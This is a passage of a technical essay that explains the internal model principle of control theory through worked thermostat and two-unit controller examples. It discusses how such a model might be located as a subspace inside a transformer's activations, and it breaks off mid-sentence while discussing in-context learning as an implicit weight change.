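# Locating an internal model inside a neural network whose computation is distributed

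## The internal model principle and its assumption of a separate controller

The internal model principle is a group of theorems in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system in a desired state despite disturbances. Stated informally, a controller that removes errors completely by feedback must contain a copy of the process that causes them. The theorems concern machines in which the controller is a recognisable part, such as a thermostat wired to a boiler. An artificial neural network has no such part. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers together, and if the finished network does contain a copy of some outside process, that copy may be spread across many of those numbers, which may also serve other purposes. Anyone applying the principle to a network must therefore find the controller first.

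### A heated room

Take a room with a target temperature of 20 degrees, while the air outdoors is at 16. Every hour the room loses half of the difference between its own temperature and the outdoor one, so at the target it would lose 2 degrees an hour. Call this loss d. In the language of control theory the weather, which generates the disturbance d, is the exosystem. The room with its heater is the plant, and the device that sets the amount of heat u is the controller. The controller receives the tracking error e, which is the target temperature minus the actual one. Regulation is perfect once e is zero and stays zero. From one hour to the next the error follows the rule

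next e = e/2 + d − u.

The simplest controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, u = k·e. It can't hold the room at the target, because at zero error it would supply no heat and the room would cool. The temperature instead settles where the remaining error produces just enough heat to keep it steady. With k = 1, the room settles 1.33 degrees below the target. A larger k reduces this shortfall, but at k = 1.5 or above the temperature oscillates without settling, so whenever the temperature does settle, the shortfall is more than 1 degree.

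An integrator removes it. The controller now keeps a running total z of past errors (next z = z + e) and supplies u = z + 1.5e. Suppose the room starts at the target with z = 0. After one hour it is 2 degrees too cold, and z is still 0. In the second hour the controller supplies 3 degrees of heat, the error returns to zero and z rises to 2. From then on z stays at 2 and the heater supplies 2 degrees an hour, exactly cancelling the loss. If the outdoor temperature drops to 14 and stays there, d becomes 3, and two hours later z is also 3.

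While the error is zero, the rule for z reduces to "next z = z". The weather in this example follows the same rule, "next d = d", because the disturbance is constant. So the controller contains a small dynamical system that behaves as the weather does and holds the same value. This is an internal model in the control theory sense. If d instead alternated between 3 and 1 from hour to hour, an integrator could not cancel the changing heat loss, because the heat it supplies stays constant while the error is zero. Perfect regulation would then need a controller with a part that alternates by itself, in step with the weather, while the error stays zero.

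### How engineers came to the theorem

Engineers used internal models well before anyone proved them necessary. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces this practical knowledge to the frequency-domain theory that Bell Telephone Laboratories had helped to establish by the 1930s. Error feedback alone requires high loop gain (a large k, in the room) to reduce the final error, but adding a model of the signal generator brings the error to zero at moderate gain. The integrator in the widely used PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a familiar example of such a model. The general idea also appeared in psychology, where Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that people predict events by running a working model of reality in their heads.

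An internal model is enough for perfect regulation. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, showed that one is also necessary in linear systems with several inputs and outputs, if the regulator must stay stable and keep its output on target when the system's parameters shift slightly. Every such regulator needs feedback of the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a suitably repeated model of the dynamics that generate the reference and disturbance signals. Wonham and Francis (1976) followed with *The internal model principle of control theory* in *Automatica*.

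In the same year, Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) dropped the linear equations. It used abstract automata, which have only a set of states and a rule for the next state, and concluded that "a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model" of the outside world to which it responds. Hepburn and Wonham had extended the principle to nonlinear systems on smooth manifolds by 1984, according to the bibliography of *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*. Two later surveys, *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience* (Huang, Isidori, Wonham and colleagues, 2019) and *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), cover the control theory alongside work on living organisms. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) treats the principle as a template for a class of results. The abstract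 version is the natural starting point for a neural network because it requires neither linearity nor any particular hardware.

### The abstract theorem

Wonham restated the abstract version in 2018 using only sets and functions. In this version, as in the room, the total system has three factors (exosystem, controller and plant), and its state is a triple of their states.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the heated room |
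|---|---|---|
| X = X_E × X_C × X_P | states of the total system | triples (d, z, e) |
| α : X → X | one-step map | d stays; z becomes z + e; e becomes d − z − e |
| α_E : X_E → X_E | the exosystem's own map | d stays |
| γ : X → X_C | controller projection | (d, z, e) goes to z |
| K ⊆ X | target set | all states with e = 0 |

(The rule for e comes from putting u = z + 1.5e into the earlier equation.) Four conditions then have to hold.

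Internal stability means that in the long run the exosystem drives everything else. For each state of the exosystem there is one corresponding state of the total system, different exosystem states have different counterparts, and the correspondence survives each time step. The set A of these counterparts must also attract the whole system: from any starting point, the state enters A after finitely many steps and never leaves. Wonham's comparison is with an orchestra and an attentive but passive audience. In the room, A consists of the states (d, d, 0), where the integrator holds the value of the loss and the error is zero, and the system gets there within two hours from anywhere. (Wonham assumes a finite X to avoid technicalities. The room's states are real numbers, but its finite arrival time serves the same purpose.)

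Perfect regulation means that A lies inside K. K may also contain states that the system leaves immediately, so having zero error at one moment does not mean the error will stay at zero. The room started in such a state, with zero error, but z was 0 and the loss was 2, so an hour later the room was too cold.

The result depends most on the error feedback condition, which requires the controller to be autonomous on K, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state. Formally, if x and x′ both lie in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)). The controller's only input is the error signal, so it receives no input when the error is zero. The name "error feedback" can mislead because the condition describes the controller's behaviour in this case. This is a strong idealisation, since the error in an actual device is rarely exactly zero.

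The remaining condition, detectability, requires that any two different exosystem states in A eventually lead to different controller states, so that one can work out the exosystem's state from the sequence of controller states. If the description of the weather also included the colour of the sky, which has no effect on the heat loss, z would run through the same values under a blue sky and a grey one, and detectability would fail. Wonham notes that one can drop the condition by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges states that produce the same sequence of controller states.

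From these conditions three conclusions follow.

1. There is exactly one map α_C : X_C → X_C such that α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
2. On A, applying γ and then α_C gives the same result as applying α and then γ.
3. On A, γ is injective: different states in A have different controller states.

The first conclusion gives the controller dynamics of its own while the system is on target. To find α_C(w) for a controller state w, pick any state x in K whose controller part is w, let the whole system take one step, and read off the new controller state. Error feedback guarantees that the choice of x makes no difference. (Every controller state has to occur somewhere in K for this to work, as every value of z does in the room.)

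The second conclusion is that, on A, these dynamics copy the exosystem's. Letting the world run for an hour and then reading the controller's state gives the same result as reading the state now and applying the controller's own rule for an hour. The controller therefore keeps pace with the exosystem without receiving anything from it. This conclusion is the first one restricted to A, which lies inside K because regulation is perfect.

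The third conclusion, injectivity, rules out worthless copies. Without it, a controller with a single state would count as a copy of any exosystem, because its one state always goes to itself. To see why injectivity holds, suppose two different states in A had the same controller state. By autonomy, their next controller states would also be the same, and so would all later ones, which contradicts detectability. So different states in A have different controller states, and the controller needs at least as many states as the exosystem. If the heat loss can take seven values, z must be able to take at least seven.

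The proof is short, and a sceptic may feel that its assumptions already contain most of the result. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of "internal model" is far too permissive. This objection matters a great deal when someone looks for matches inside a network.

### Assuming feedback and deriving it

Everything so far concerns what Wonham calls Assertion 1, that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model. To apply it, we must already know that the controller runs on its own when the error is zero. Assertion 2 derives error feedback instead of assuming it. If regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change, then the controller must have error feedback, and therefore an internal model.

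The room example shows why robustness matters. A timer with no thermometer that supplies 2 degrees of heat every hour holds the room at 20 degrees while the outdoor temperature stays at 16, but only because someone set it to the right number. If the heater ages and delivers only 90 per cent of its nominal heat, the timer leaves the room 0.4 degrees too cold. With the integrator controlling the same heater, the integrator's output rises to about 2.22 and the error returns to zero.

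Wonham's argument for Assertion 2 adds a set of parameters for each of the three factors (exosystem, plant and controller) and requires stability, perfect regulation and detectability at every setting. It also needs an assumption he calls rich parameter perturbation. For a fixed exosystem state, varying the exosystem's parameters must take the perturbed exosystem state through all of X_E, and varying the plant's parameters must take the corresponding plant state through all of X_P. On the attractor, Wonham's equations determine the controller's next state from the original exosystem state and the controller's own parameters. These stay fixed while the perturbed exosystem and plant states run through every possible value, so the controller's next state cannot depend on either of them. It depends only on the controller's current state, which means the controller is autonomous, and the rest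 of the argument goes as before.

Assertion 2 places a much stronger requirement on the perturbations than requiring a thermostat to work with an old heater. It is still the more attractive assertion for anyone interested in neural networks, because it infers how a system must work inside from what it achieves under varied conditions, and nobody deliberately wires a trained network for error feedback.

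### The hope for a selection theorem

In agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies mathematically what agents are and how they are built, a result that supports this kind of inference, from a system's good performance to its internal structure, is called a selection theorem. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines it as a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model or competition for profit. "Kind of agent" refers to the agent's internal make-up: which components represent it, how they exchange information with each other and the environment, and how they relate to the underlying physical or computational system.

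*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* sets out what these researchers would like to show, which is that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process that uses it. Wonham's result resembles the world-model half of this inference, since regulation is a modest form of steering and "a dynamic model of the outside world" sounds like a world model. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* reports that small changes to the principle were not enough to turn it into a theorem of the form "an optimizer must contain a world model".

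The room example shows some of the reasons. The copy in the theorem covers only what happens while the system is on target, but a system that steers from bad states to good ones would seem to need a model of the bad states too. The theorem includes neither search nor any account of how the controller chooses among actions. Everything in it is also deterministic. If the weather changed at random, an autonomous controller would stop matching it at the first unpredictable change.

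*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. It counts the internal model principle among the forerunners of its selection theorems but notes that the older results concern specialised, exactly optimal regulation. Its own theorems allow agents that act partly at random and fall short of the optimum. When the agent sees the full state of its environment, the test is a kind of bet on how often taking action a in state s will lead to state s′. The agent first commits to one of two predictions, "at most k of n attempts will lead to s′" or "more than k will", and then has to carry out the n attempts. Repeating the test for every k from 0 to n shows where the agent switches predictions, which reveals the transition probability implicit in its choices.

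A small case shows how this works. If a leads from s to s′ with probability 0.7 and n is 10, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" for k from 0 to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. That makes seven bets on "more than k". Nayebi's estimator subtracts one half and divides by n, which gives 0.65. For an imperfect agent he bounds the average error of such estimates by

t/√n + δ/c, plus a term of order 1/n,

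where δ is the average regret (the share of the best achievable success probability that the agent misses) and t and c are constants that depend on how clear-cut a bet has to be before a wrong choice counts heavily. If the better bet has to win at least three times in four, t is about 1.7 and c about 0.67. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound comes to roughly 0.05, apart from the small last term.

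This is a real advance on assuming perfect regulation. But the estimator works from the agent's choices, which are the output of the whole agent. A low error therefore shows that the agent contains the information about the environment, but not which activations hold it or whether they behave like a model from one step to the next. Wonham's theorem can locate its model because it starts from a system already divided into parts.

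### What a network offers instead

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of activations called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Attention moves information between token positions. At each position, the network computes how relevant the earlier positions are and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance.

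A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but measuring one then also picks up some of the other two.

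None of these terms means "controller". In Wonham's theorem, γ is "the natural projection" because he builds X as a product with X_C as one factor. He remarks that controller and plant need not be sharply separated, and that he separates them for intuition and out of tradition. Yet the boundary matters even in the heated room. If the room's temperature is counted as part of the controller, error feedback fails, because with zero error and a given z the next error is d − z, which depends on the weather.

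Drawing the boundary in the wrong place is the milder difficulty. Suppose the controller's wiring diagram is lost and an engineer can read only two dials, p = z + e and q = z − e. In the first hour z and e are both 0, so both dials read 0. An hour later, p is 2 and q is −2 if the heat loss is 2, and p is 3 and q is −3 if the loss is 3. With the system on target, the same reading has led to different next readings, so neither dial is autonomous. An engineer who tested the dials one at a time would conclude that the room has no controller of the kind the theorem requires. But half the sum of the two dials is z, which meets every condition. Only the choice of γ has changed, since the room, the heater and the weather are the same as before.

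A transformer has thousands of activations at every token position in every layer. Its designers chose the layers and the attention operations, but training determined what the activations represent, and there is no record of which combination of them, if any, serves as z. For a network, we have to find γ, which Wonham could write down before he began.

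## Stating the criterion for a subspace instead of a physical part

The engineer with the two dials could recover z by averaging the readings. Linear control theory generalizes this step by treating the internal model as a set of directions in the controller's state space. These directions need not line up with any physical part.

### A controller whose integrator sits in neither unit

Suppose a plant has a single state x, which follows the rule

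x' = −x + u + d.

Here x' is the rate at which x changes (time is now continuous, whereas the heated room went hour by hour), u is the control action and d is a constant disturbance. The error is e = x, so the task is to bring x to zero. The controller has two units, z1 and z2:

z1' = −z1 + z2 + 2e,  z2' = z1 − z2,  u = −z1.

Neither unit is an integrator. While the error is zero, each one drifts towards the other's value, so its change depends on the other unit as well as itself. The pair still regulates perfectly. Once everything has stopped changing, the equation for z2 gives z1 = z2, the equation for z1 then gives e = 0, and the plant's equation gives u = −d. With d = 3, both units settle at 3.

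Half the sum of the units, m = (z1 + z2)/2, and half their difference, r = (z1 − z2)/2, make the mechanism visible. In these variables the same controller reads

m' = e,  r' = −2r + e,  u = −(m + r).

So m is an integrator like the one in the heated room, while r decays without input. Raising m by one raises both units by one, which means the integrator lies along the direction (1,1) in the plane of z1 and z2. The decaying part lies along (1,−1).

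### The regulator equations

Adding and subtracting worked because the controller was small and its equations were known. The general argument needs neither a lucky guess nor a small controller. The KTH lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle* set up the linear problem with an exosystem, a plant and an error:

w' = Sw,  x' = Ax + Bu + Pw,  e = Cx − Qw.

The vector w holds the disturbances and reference signals together, and x may now have many entries. The capital letters are fixed matrices (A and K no longer mean the sets they named in Wonham's theorem). The controller receives only the error:

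z' = Gz + He,  u = Kz.

In the example w is d, S is 0, and G has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

Two conditions keep the problem meaningful. First, without disturbances or references, the loop of plant and controller must settle to zero from any starting point. Second, no part of w may fade by itself, since the error due to a fading disturbance would fade too. In terms of eigenvalues (the rates at which a linear system's basic patterns of motion grow or shrink), every eigenvalue of the loop has a negative real part, and no eigenvalue of S does.

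The states of plant and controller then end up as fixed functions of w, namely x = Πw and z = Σw. To find the matrices Π and Σ, solve

ΠS = AΠ + BKΣ + P,  ΣS = GΣ + H(CΠ − Q).

These equations have exactly one solution because the loop and the exosystem share no eigenvalue. Substituting them into the equations of motion shows that the differences x − Πw and z − Σw behave like the states of the undisturbed loop, so both go to zero.

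In the long run, therefore, the error equals (CΠ − Q)w. Since w does not fade, the error can vanish for every w only if CΠ = Q. Write Γ for KΣ, the matrix that turns w into the final control action. The equation for Π and the zero-error condition become

ΠS = AΠ + BΓ + P,  CΠ = Q.

Control theorists call these the regulator equations. They concern only the plant. Πw is the state the plant must be in to stay on target, and Γw is the action that keeps it there. In the example, Π = 0 and Γ = −1, because x must be 0 and u must be −d. If the equations have no solution, no controller can keep the plant on target.

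### The internal model as an invariant subspace

The equation for Σ simplifies as well. Its last term contains CΠ − Q, which is now zero, and what remains is a condition on the controller:

ΣS = GΣ,  KΣ = Γ.

The first of these is the linear form of the match in Wonham's abstract theorem. While the error is zero, the controller state remains equal to Σw as w evolves. The condition KΣ = Γ adds that this state produces the control action the plant needs. In the example, Σ maps d to the controller state (d, d). The controller stays there when the error is zero, and its output is −d.

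Observability replaces detectability as the condition that rules out worthless copies. The pair (Γ, S) is observable if the exosystem's starting state can be determined from the signal Γw over time. Suppose Σ maps some starting state w to zero. With no error coming in, a linear controller that starts at zero stays at zero, and so does its output. Since that output is Γw, w produces the same signal as the zero state, so observability implies that w is zero. Applying this argument to the difference between two states shows that Σ maps distinct states to distinct states.

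The internal model is therefore the image of Σ, written im Σ, the set of all controller states Σw. It is an invariant subspace because G sends Σw to ΣSw, which is also in im Σ, so the controller stays in this set while the error is zero. Within it, G acts as S does, apart from a change of coordinates. To apply the criterion, one looks for a subspace, rather than a unit or physical part, that G maps into itself, on which G acts as S does, and from which K produces the required action.

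Schumacher's *The Algebraic Regulator Problem from the State-Space Point of View* proves the principle in this form, showing that there is an invariant subspace on which the controller's dynamics are similar to those of the signals. A lemma in Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* uses the same map to embed the exosystem in part of the regulating system.

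### Removing units and removing directions

An experimenter who did not know where the integrator was might use ablation, a common way to study an unknown mechanism. Ablation means holding one part at a fixed value and watching what goes wrong. The table gives the error that remains in the example when d = 3.

| Held at zero | What the resting state requires | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | z1 = z2 = 3 | 0 |
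| Unit z2 | z1 = 2e, so e = 3 − 2e | 1 |
| Unit z1 | u = 0, so e = 3 | 3 |
| (1,1) component, m | r = e/2, so e = 3 − e/2 | 2 |
| (1,−1) component, r | m' = e, so e = 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit spoils the regulation. Removing z1 does more damage because z1 is the controller's only connection to the plant, so without it the controller does nothing. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time might conclude from this damage that z1 stores the disturbance. The size of the damage is a poor guide here, since removing the integrator itself leaves a smaller error than removing z1.

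The directions have more clearly separate roles. Without m, the controller can only respond in proportion to the error, like the thermostat without an integrator. Without r, it still removes the error completely, but deviations shrink more slowly, as exp(−t/2) instead of exp(−t). So r makes the loop settle faster but doesn't help store d.

The result also depends on the value at which the experimenter freezes a component. If the experimenter freezes m at 3 instead of 0, the error is zero as long as d is 3, and no damage is visible. When d rises to 4, an error of 2/3 appears and stays. Like the timer from the heated room, the frozen integrator is correct for only one setting.

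Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen showed in *The Structure of Robust Controllers for Distributed Parameter Systems* that this division applies to a broad class of robust linear controllers, which split into a "servocompensator", containing the internal model, and a stabilising controller. Their result guarantees the split only after a suitable decomposition of the controller's state space, and it does not require the decomposition to match the controller's physical units.

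### Changing the basis

The controller with m and r and the controller with z1 and z2 produce the same action for every error signal, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them, although the integrator is a single unit in one and is spread over both units in the other. In general, any invertible matrix T turns a controller with state z into an equivalent one with state Tz and matrices TGT⁻¹, TH and KT⁻¹. The internal model moves from im Σ to its image under T. With a thousand units and a random T, the internal model is spread over practically every unit.

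Even when engineers build a controller with labelled parts, its internal model need not lie within one of them. The controller in *Output regulation and internal model principle* has one block that estimates the plant's state and another that estimates w. When regulation is perfect, both estimates are correct, so the blocks hold Πw and w, and the invariant subspace consists of these pairs. Whenever Π is not zero, as when the plant has to follow a moving reference, the subspace involves both blocks, so treating the block labelled "estimate of w" as the internal model would give the wrong subspace.

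A biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which steers towards nutrients by reacting to changes in concentration and adapting to any constant level. Sontag analyses a model with two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without a bound molecule. Their sum, the total concentration of receptors, changes at a rate equal to the regulated output, which is the gap between the receptors' activity and its resting level. The sum therefore integrates this error, although neither variable does so alone.

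The direction in which the model's state varies can differ from the direction of the weights that read its value. In the two-unit example, the integrator and the weights that read it (half of each unit) both point along (1,1) because the matrix G happens to be symmetric. Suppose an instrument reports y = 2·z2 instead of z2. With the system on target, the state (z1, y) now lies along (1,2), but the combination that integrates the error is z1 + y/2, whose weights point along (2,1). An experimenter who finds the weights by decoding and then pushes the state along them will also disturb the fading part of the controller.

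### Why several errors require several copies

So far one copy of the exosystem has been enough. A controller that has to hold two errors at zero despite faults in the plant needs more than one copy, which Francis and Wonham called a "suitably reduplicated model".

Suppose the same disturbance d acts twice as strongly on a second plant, so that x2' = −x2 + u2 + 2d, while the first plant stays as before. A single integrator can control both plants by accumulating the first error (m' = e1) and supplying u1 = −m and u2 = −2m. With d = 3, m settles at 3, the actions settle at −3 and −6, and both errors go to zero.

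Now the second actuator loses 10 per cent of its strength. The first error still drives m to 3, but the second plant receives −5.4 instead of −6, and an error of 0.6 remains. One integrator can't correct this error because it can only scale the two actions up or down together. With a separate integrator for each error, the controller can correct both, and the integrators settle at 3 and about 6.67. The disturbance is still a single constant, but the controller now has two independent directions in which a constant can persist.

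*Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) defines the general requirement, a "p-copy internal model", where p is the number of regulated outputs. For every frequency ω in the exosystem, the controller must have at least p independent directions that oscillate at ω by themselves. In symbols,

dim ker(iω − G) ≥ p,

where ker denotes the set of vectors that a matrix sends to zero. A constant has frequency zero, so the condition for the two plants is that G sends at least two independent directions to zero. For finitely many outputs and a loop that settles exponentially fast, *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) states that a controller solves the robust problem if and only if it has such a model.

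In *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013) explained why the controller needs p copies and not fewer by considering each altered plant separately. For each one, the controller needs a state that persists at the exosystem's frequency and whose control action, after passing through the altered plant, gives exactly the required output. In the example, these states are (3, 6) before the fault and (3, 6.67) after it. If the plant can change in any way, the required states point in p independent directions. They proved that arbitrarily small rank-one changes, the simplest type, to any one of the plant's four matrices are enough to make all p copies necessary.

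A controller that has to handle only some kinds of change may need fewer integrators. If both actuators in the example weaken by the same 10 per cent, the single integrator settles at 3.33 and both errors return to zero. Paunonen and Pohjolainen found another case in a vibrating system with uncertain damping, where a one-dimensional controller keeps tracking constant references because the damping does not affect the system's response to constant inputs. They also studied three identical shock absorbers, starting with a one-dimensional controller and adding dimensions only as needed to handle a chosen set of faults.

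These results affect how large a subspace to look for. Under full robustness, the subspace is large enough to hold p copies, but any one version of the plant uses only part of it. In the example, that part lies along (1, 2) before the fault and along (1, 2.22) after it, so an experimenter who studied only the intact plant would find a line and miss the plane that contains it. Training exposes a network only to the variations in its data, so these results don't imply that a trained network will have the full set of copies.

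### When the controller observes more than the error

The derivation relied on the controller's input being zero when the output is on target. If the controller in the example could also measure d, it could supply u = −d. The error would go to zero, and the controller would have no state and therefore no internal model. Schumacher specifies that the internal model need not exist if the controller has observations that are independent of the regulated output. He calls the usual assumption that the observations and the regulated output coincide "a serious specialization".

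The lecture notes give a similar solution, u = K(x − Πw) + Γw, for a controller that observes everything, where K now denotes a gain on the plant's state. The designer calculates Π and Γ using the exosystem's matrix S, which is a model of the exosystem, but the finished controller only multiplies its current observations by fixed numbers. In a neural network, this kind of knowledge would be in the weights, and no activations would track the environment by themselves.

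Bin and colleagues describe the general nonlinear case, in which a smooth function τ replaces the matrix Σ and a curved surface may replace the flat subspace. The controller has to reproduce the control action required for regulation, which can look quite unlike the exosystem. Suppose the exosystem generates an oscillation w1 and its square acts on the plant, x' = −x + u + w1². The required action, −w1², is a constant plus an oscillation at twice the original frequency. A controller with an integrator and an oscillator at the doubled frequency can regulate perfectly, although no part of it oscillates at the exosystem's frequency. It also can't distinguish w from −w, since both give the same w1².

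Exact robustness is also much harder to achieve. Bin and colleagues report a proof that no controller with finitely many state variables can keep the error at exactly zero for nonlinear systems under unstructured perturbations. In trained networks, we could expect at most an approximately invariant surface.

### Components and subsystems

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo define a subsystem as a forward-invariant set of states, meaning that once the system is in the set, it stays there whatever inputs arrive. They use "component" for a part such as the controller, which people would ordinarily call a subsystem.

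The complete example has the state (d, x, z1, z2). The states of the form (d, 0, d, d) are a subsystem in this sense, because the system stays among them while it is on target. Describing them takes variables from the environment, the plant and the controller. The controller is a component of the whole system but not a subsystem of it. Within the controller, the line z1 = z2 is a subsystem only when the controller's input is set to zero, because off target a nonzero error pushes z1 but not z2 and takes the controller off the line.

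The paper's definition of a model does not require linearity. One system without inputs models another if a map sends every state of the modelled system to a state of the model, reaches every state of the model, and gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a time step. The equation ΣS = GΣ is a linear instance, with im Σ as the model. The definition allows several states of the modelled system to correspond to one state of the model. It also admits trivial cases, in which the model and the rest of the system run side by side.

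Baltieri and colleagues then prove the principle in two stages. The first stage keeps Wonham's three factors, perfect regulation, and a controller that runs by itself on target. The linear example only approaches its on-target states, so it fits in the limit. They conclude (Theorem II.13) that the controller, restricted to the states that occur on target, models the full system, including the plant and the controller itself. The proof is short because the required map is the projection from the full system's state to the controller's.

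The familiar conclusion that the controller models the environment requires one more assumption, that each environment state that occurs on target corresponds to exactly one state of the full system. Wonham included this assumption in internal stability. Theorem II.15 then follows, because the environment's state determines the full state, which determines the controller's state.

With a small change to the example, only one of the two theorems applies. Let the plant include a pump that cycles forever by itself and pushes on x with a force q, so that x' = −x + u + d + q. To hold x at zero, the controller has to supply −d − q, so it needs an oscillator as well as an integrator. The controller still models the full system. But the same d can occur with the pump at any point in its cycle, so the environment's state no longer determines the controller's, and Theorem II.15 does not apply. The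 oscillator corresponds to the pump, which is part of the plant, and has no counterpart in the weather.

Baltieri and colleagues find the extra assumption hard to motivate and regard Theorem II.13 as the stronger result. They are also wary of assuming that the controller runs by itself when the system is on target. If noise disturbs the plant and the target allows a margin of error, the controller must keep reacting to the noise to stay within the margin. The model in their theorems is a map between two systems that an outside analyst describes. They contrast this with an explicit mechanism inside the controller.

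One could also avoid the difficulty with the pump by counting it as part of the environment. Schumacher in effect does so. He starts with everything outside the controller in a single system and identifies the signal dynamics as, roughly, the motions that do not fade and that the control action cannot influence. The pump meets this description. In the linear theory, one can therefore calculate the line between environment and plant.

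### The boundary around the controller

The matrix G describes how the controller evolves with its error input cut off, so finding G requires knowing the boundary between the controller and everything else. The example is small enough to try every possible boundary around its three variables. For each one, the table gives the eigenvalues with every input from outside the boundary set to zero. A copy of a constant disturbance requires an eigenvalue of 0.

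| Variables inside the boundary | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| x | −1 |
| z1 | −1 |
| z2 | −1 |
| x and z1 | −1 ± 1.41i |
| x and z2 | −1, −1 |
| z1 and z2 | 0, −2 |
| x, z1 and z2 | −1, −1 ± i |

Only one of the seven choices of boundary contains the copy. A boundary around a single unit is too small, and one that includes the plant is too large. In the linear theory, including the plant always fails. The eigenvalues of a loop that settles all have negative real parts, and none of the exosystem's do, so the closed loop as a whole cannot contain an invariant subspace that copies the exosystem. The copy appears only when one opens the loop at the error.

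The subspace criterion thus allows any mixing of variables within the controller, but not mixing across its boundary. Each dial in the heated room mixed the controller's state with the plant's, so neither dial was enough on its own.

Sontag's theorem does not require a prior division into plant and controller. It assumes that the regulated output reacts to sudden changes in the input, a property he calls signal detection. Some such condition is needed because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without an internal model. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, a change of coordinates splits the system into two parts, one of which receives only the regulated output and can generate every signal to which the system adapts.

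For linear systems the split takes a single long division. Engineers summarise a linear system's response in a transfer function, a ratio of polynomials in s that gives the factor by which the system multiplies an input of the form exp(st). Constant inputs correspond to s = 0. In the example, the response of x to d is

s(s + 2) / [(s + 1)(s² + 2s + 2)],

which is zero at s = 0, as perfect regulation against constants requires. Dividing the denominator by the numerator gives s + 1, with remainder 2s + 2, and rearranging yields

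x = [1/(s + 1)] · [d − (1/s + 1/(s + 2))·x].

The factor 1/(s + 1) is the plant, the term 1/s is the integrator m, and 1/(s + 2) is the fading part r. The division has therefore recovered both sides of the loop from the loop's overall behaviour.

This is the closest the linear theory comes to finding a controller that nobody has already identified. Someone must still specify which variable is the regulated output. The method also can't show which physical variables hold m, because it uses only the system's response, and systems with different wiring can have the same response. For nonlinear systems, Sontag calls the technical conditions quite strong, and weakening them can leave an internal model that also receives the output's rates of change.

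Bin and colleagues remark that in biological applications it is very hard to think of plant and controller as different objects, because the system regulates itself. A network that acts on an outside world at least has inputs and outputs, where one can draw a first boundary. Everything the network carries from one step to the next then belongs to z, and one must specify what z contains before looking for an invariant subspace.

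## Choosing what counts as the state of a transformer

In the controller with two units, z was the pair (z1, z2), and everything else was either a fixed number or part of the plant. A transformer that acts in a loop has more candidates for the state, because its weights, activations, stored keys and values, and earlier output all affect what it does next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual engineering definition, in which the state is a sufficient statistic of the system's history. Given the state and future inputs, the system's future behavior doesn't depend on how it reached that state. A candidate therefore meets the definition if, together with the fixed weights, it determines how the network will respond to any later input.

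### One step of the loop

Suppose a language model runs the heater in the room. Every hour a program sends it a line of text with the current error, and the model replies with an amount of heat. The network turns each token of that line into a residual-stream vector. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. It compares the newest query with all the keys so far to give each position a weight, and uses these weights, which add up to one, to mix the values. Each layer does this in several parallel units called heads. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately and adds its own result to that position's vector.

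At the top, the network converts the last position's vector into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The program then sets the heater, waits an hour and sends the next error, so one step of the room may take dozens of steps of the network.

Later tokens can't change anything at earlier positions, so the program stores the keys and values from those positions in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

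| Candidate | Changes while the agent runs? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No |
| Residual vector at the newest position | Yes, the network computes a new one for every token | No, because later tokens also attend to older positions |
| Key-value cache, with the newest token | Yes, it grows | Yes |
| Token history | Yes, it grows | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Yes, it grows | Only together with the other tokens |
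| External notes | Yes | No, but they matter if the agent can read them later |

### The rule in the weights and the value in the activations

A linear controller keeps its rule in the matrix G and its current value in z. The weights of a deployed transformer correspond to the controller's matrices, since they determine how everything else changes. Suppose two copies of one model heat two rooms, one that loses 2 degrees an hour and one that loses 3. The copies have identical weights but must supply different amounts of heat, so the number that distinguishes the rooms has to be outside the weights.

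Training can store a value in the weights only if that value never changes. A network trained in a room that always lost 2 degrees might learn to output "2" regardless of the error, like the timer without a thermometer.

So a single snapshot of the activations can contain the value of an internal model but can't show its rule. Finding the rule requires comparing activations across steps or working it out from the weights.

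The division is less firm than this suggests, because the context can also change how a network treats its next input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of some context on one token is equivalent to a temporary change in the MLP's weights. Suppose attention outputs the vector a = (2, 0) without the context and (2, 3) with it, and the MLP begins by adding the two entries, which means its weights W are (1, 1). The sum is 2 without the context and 5 with it. Leaving the context out and changing the weights to (2.5, 1) also gives 5. In general the smallest change that works is

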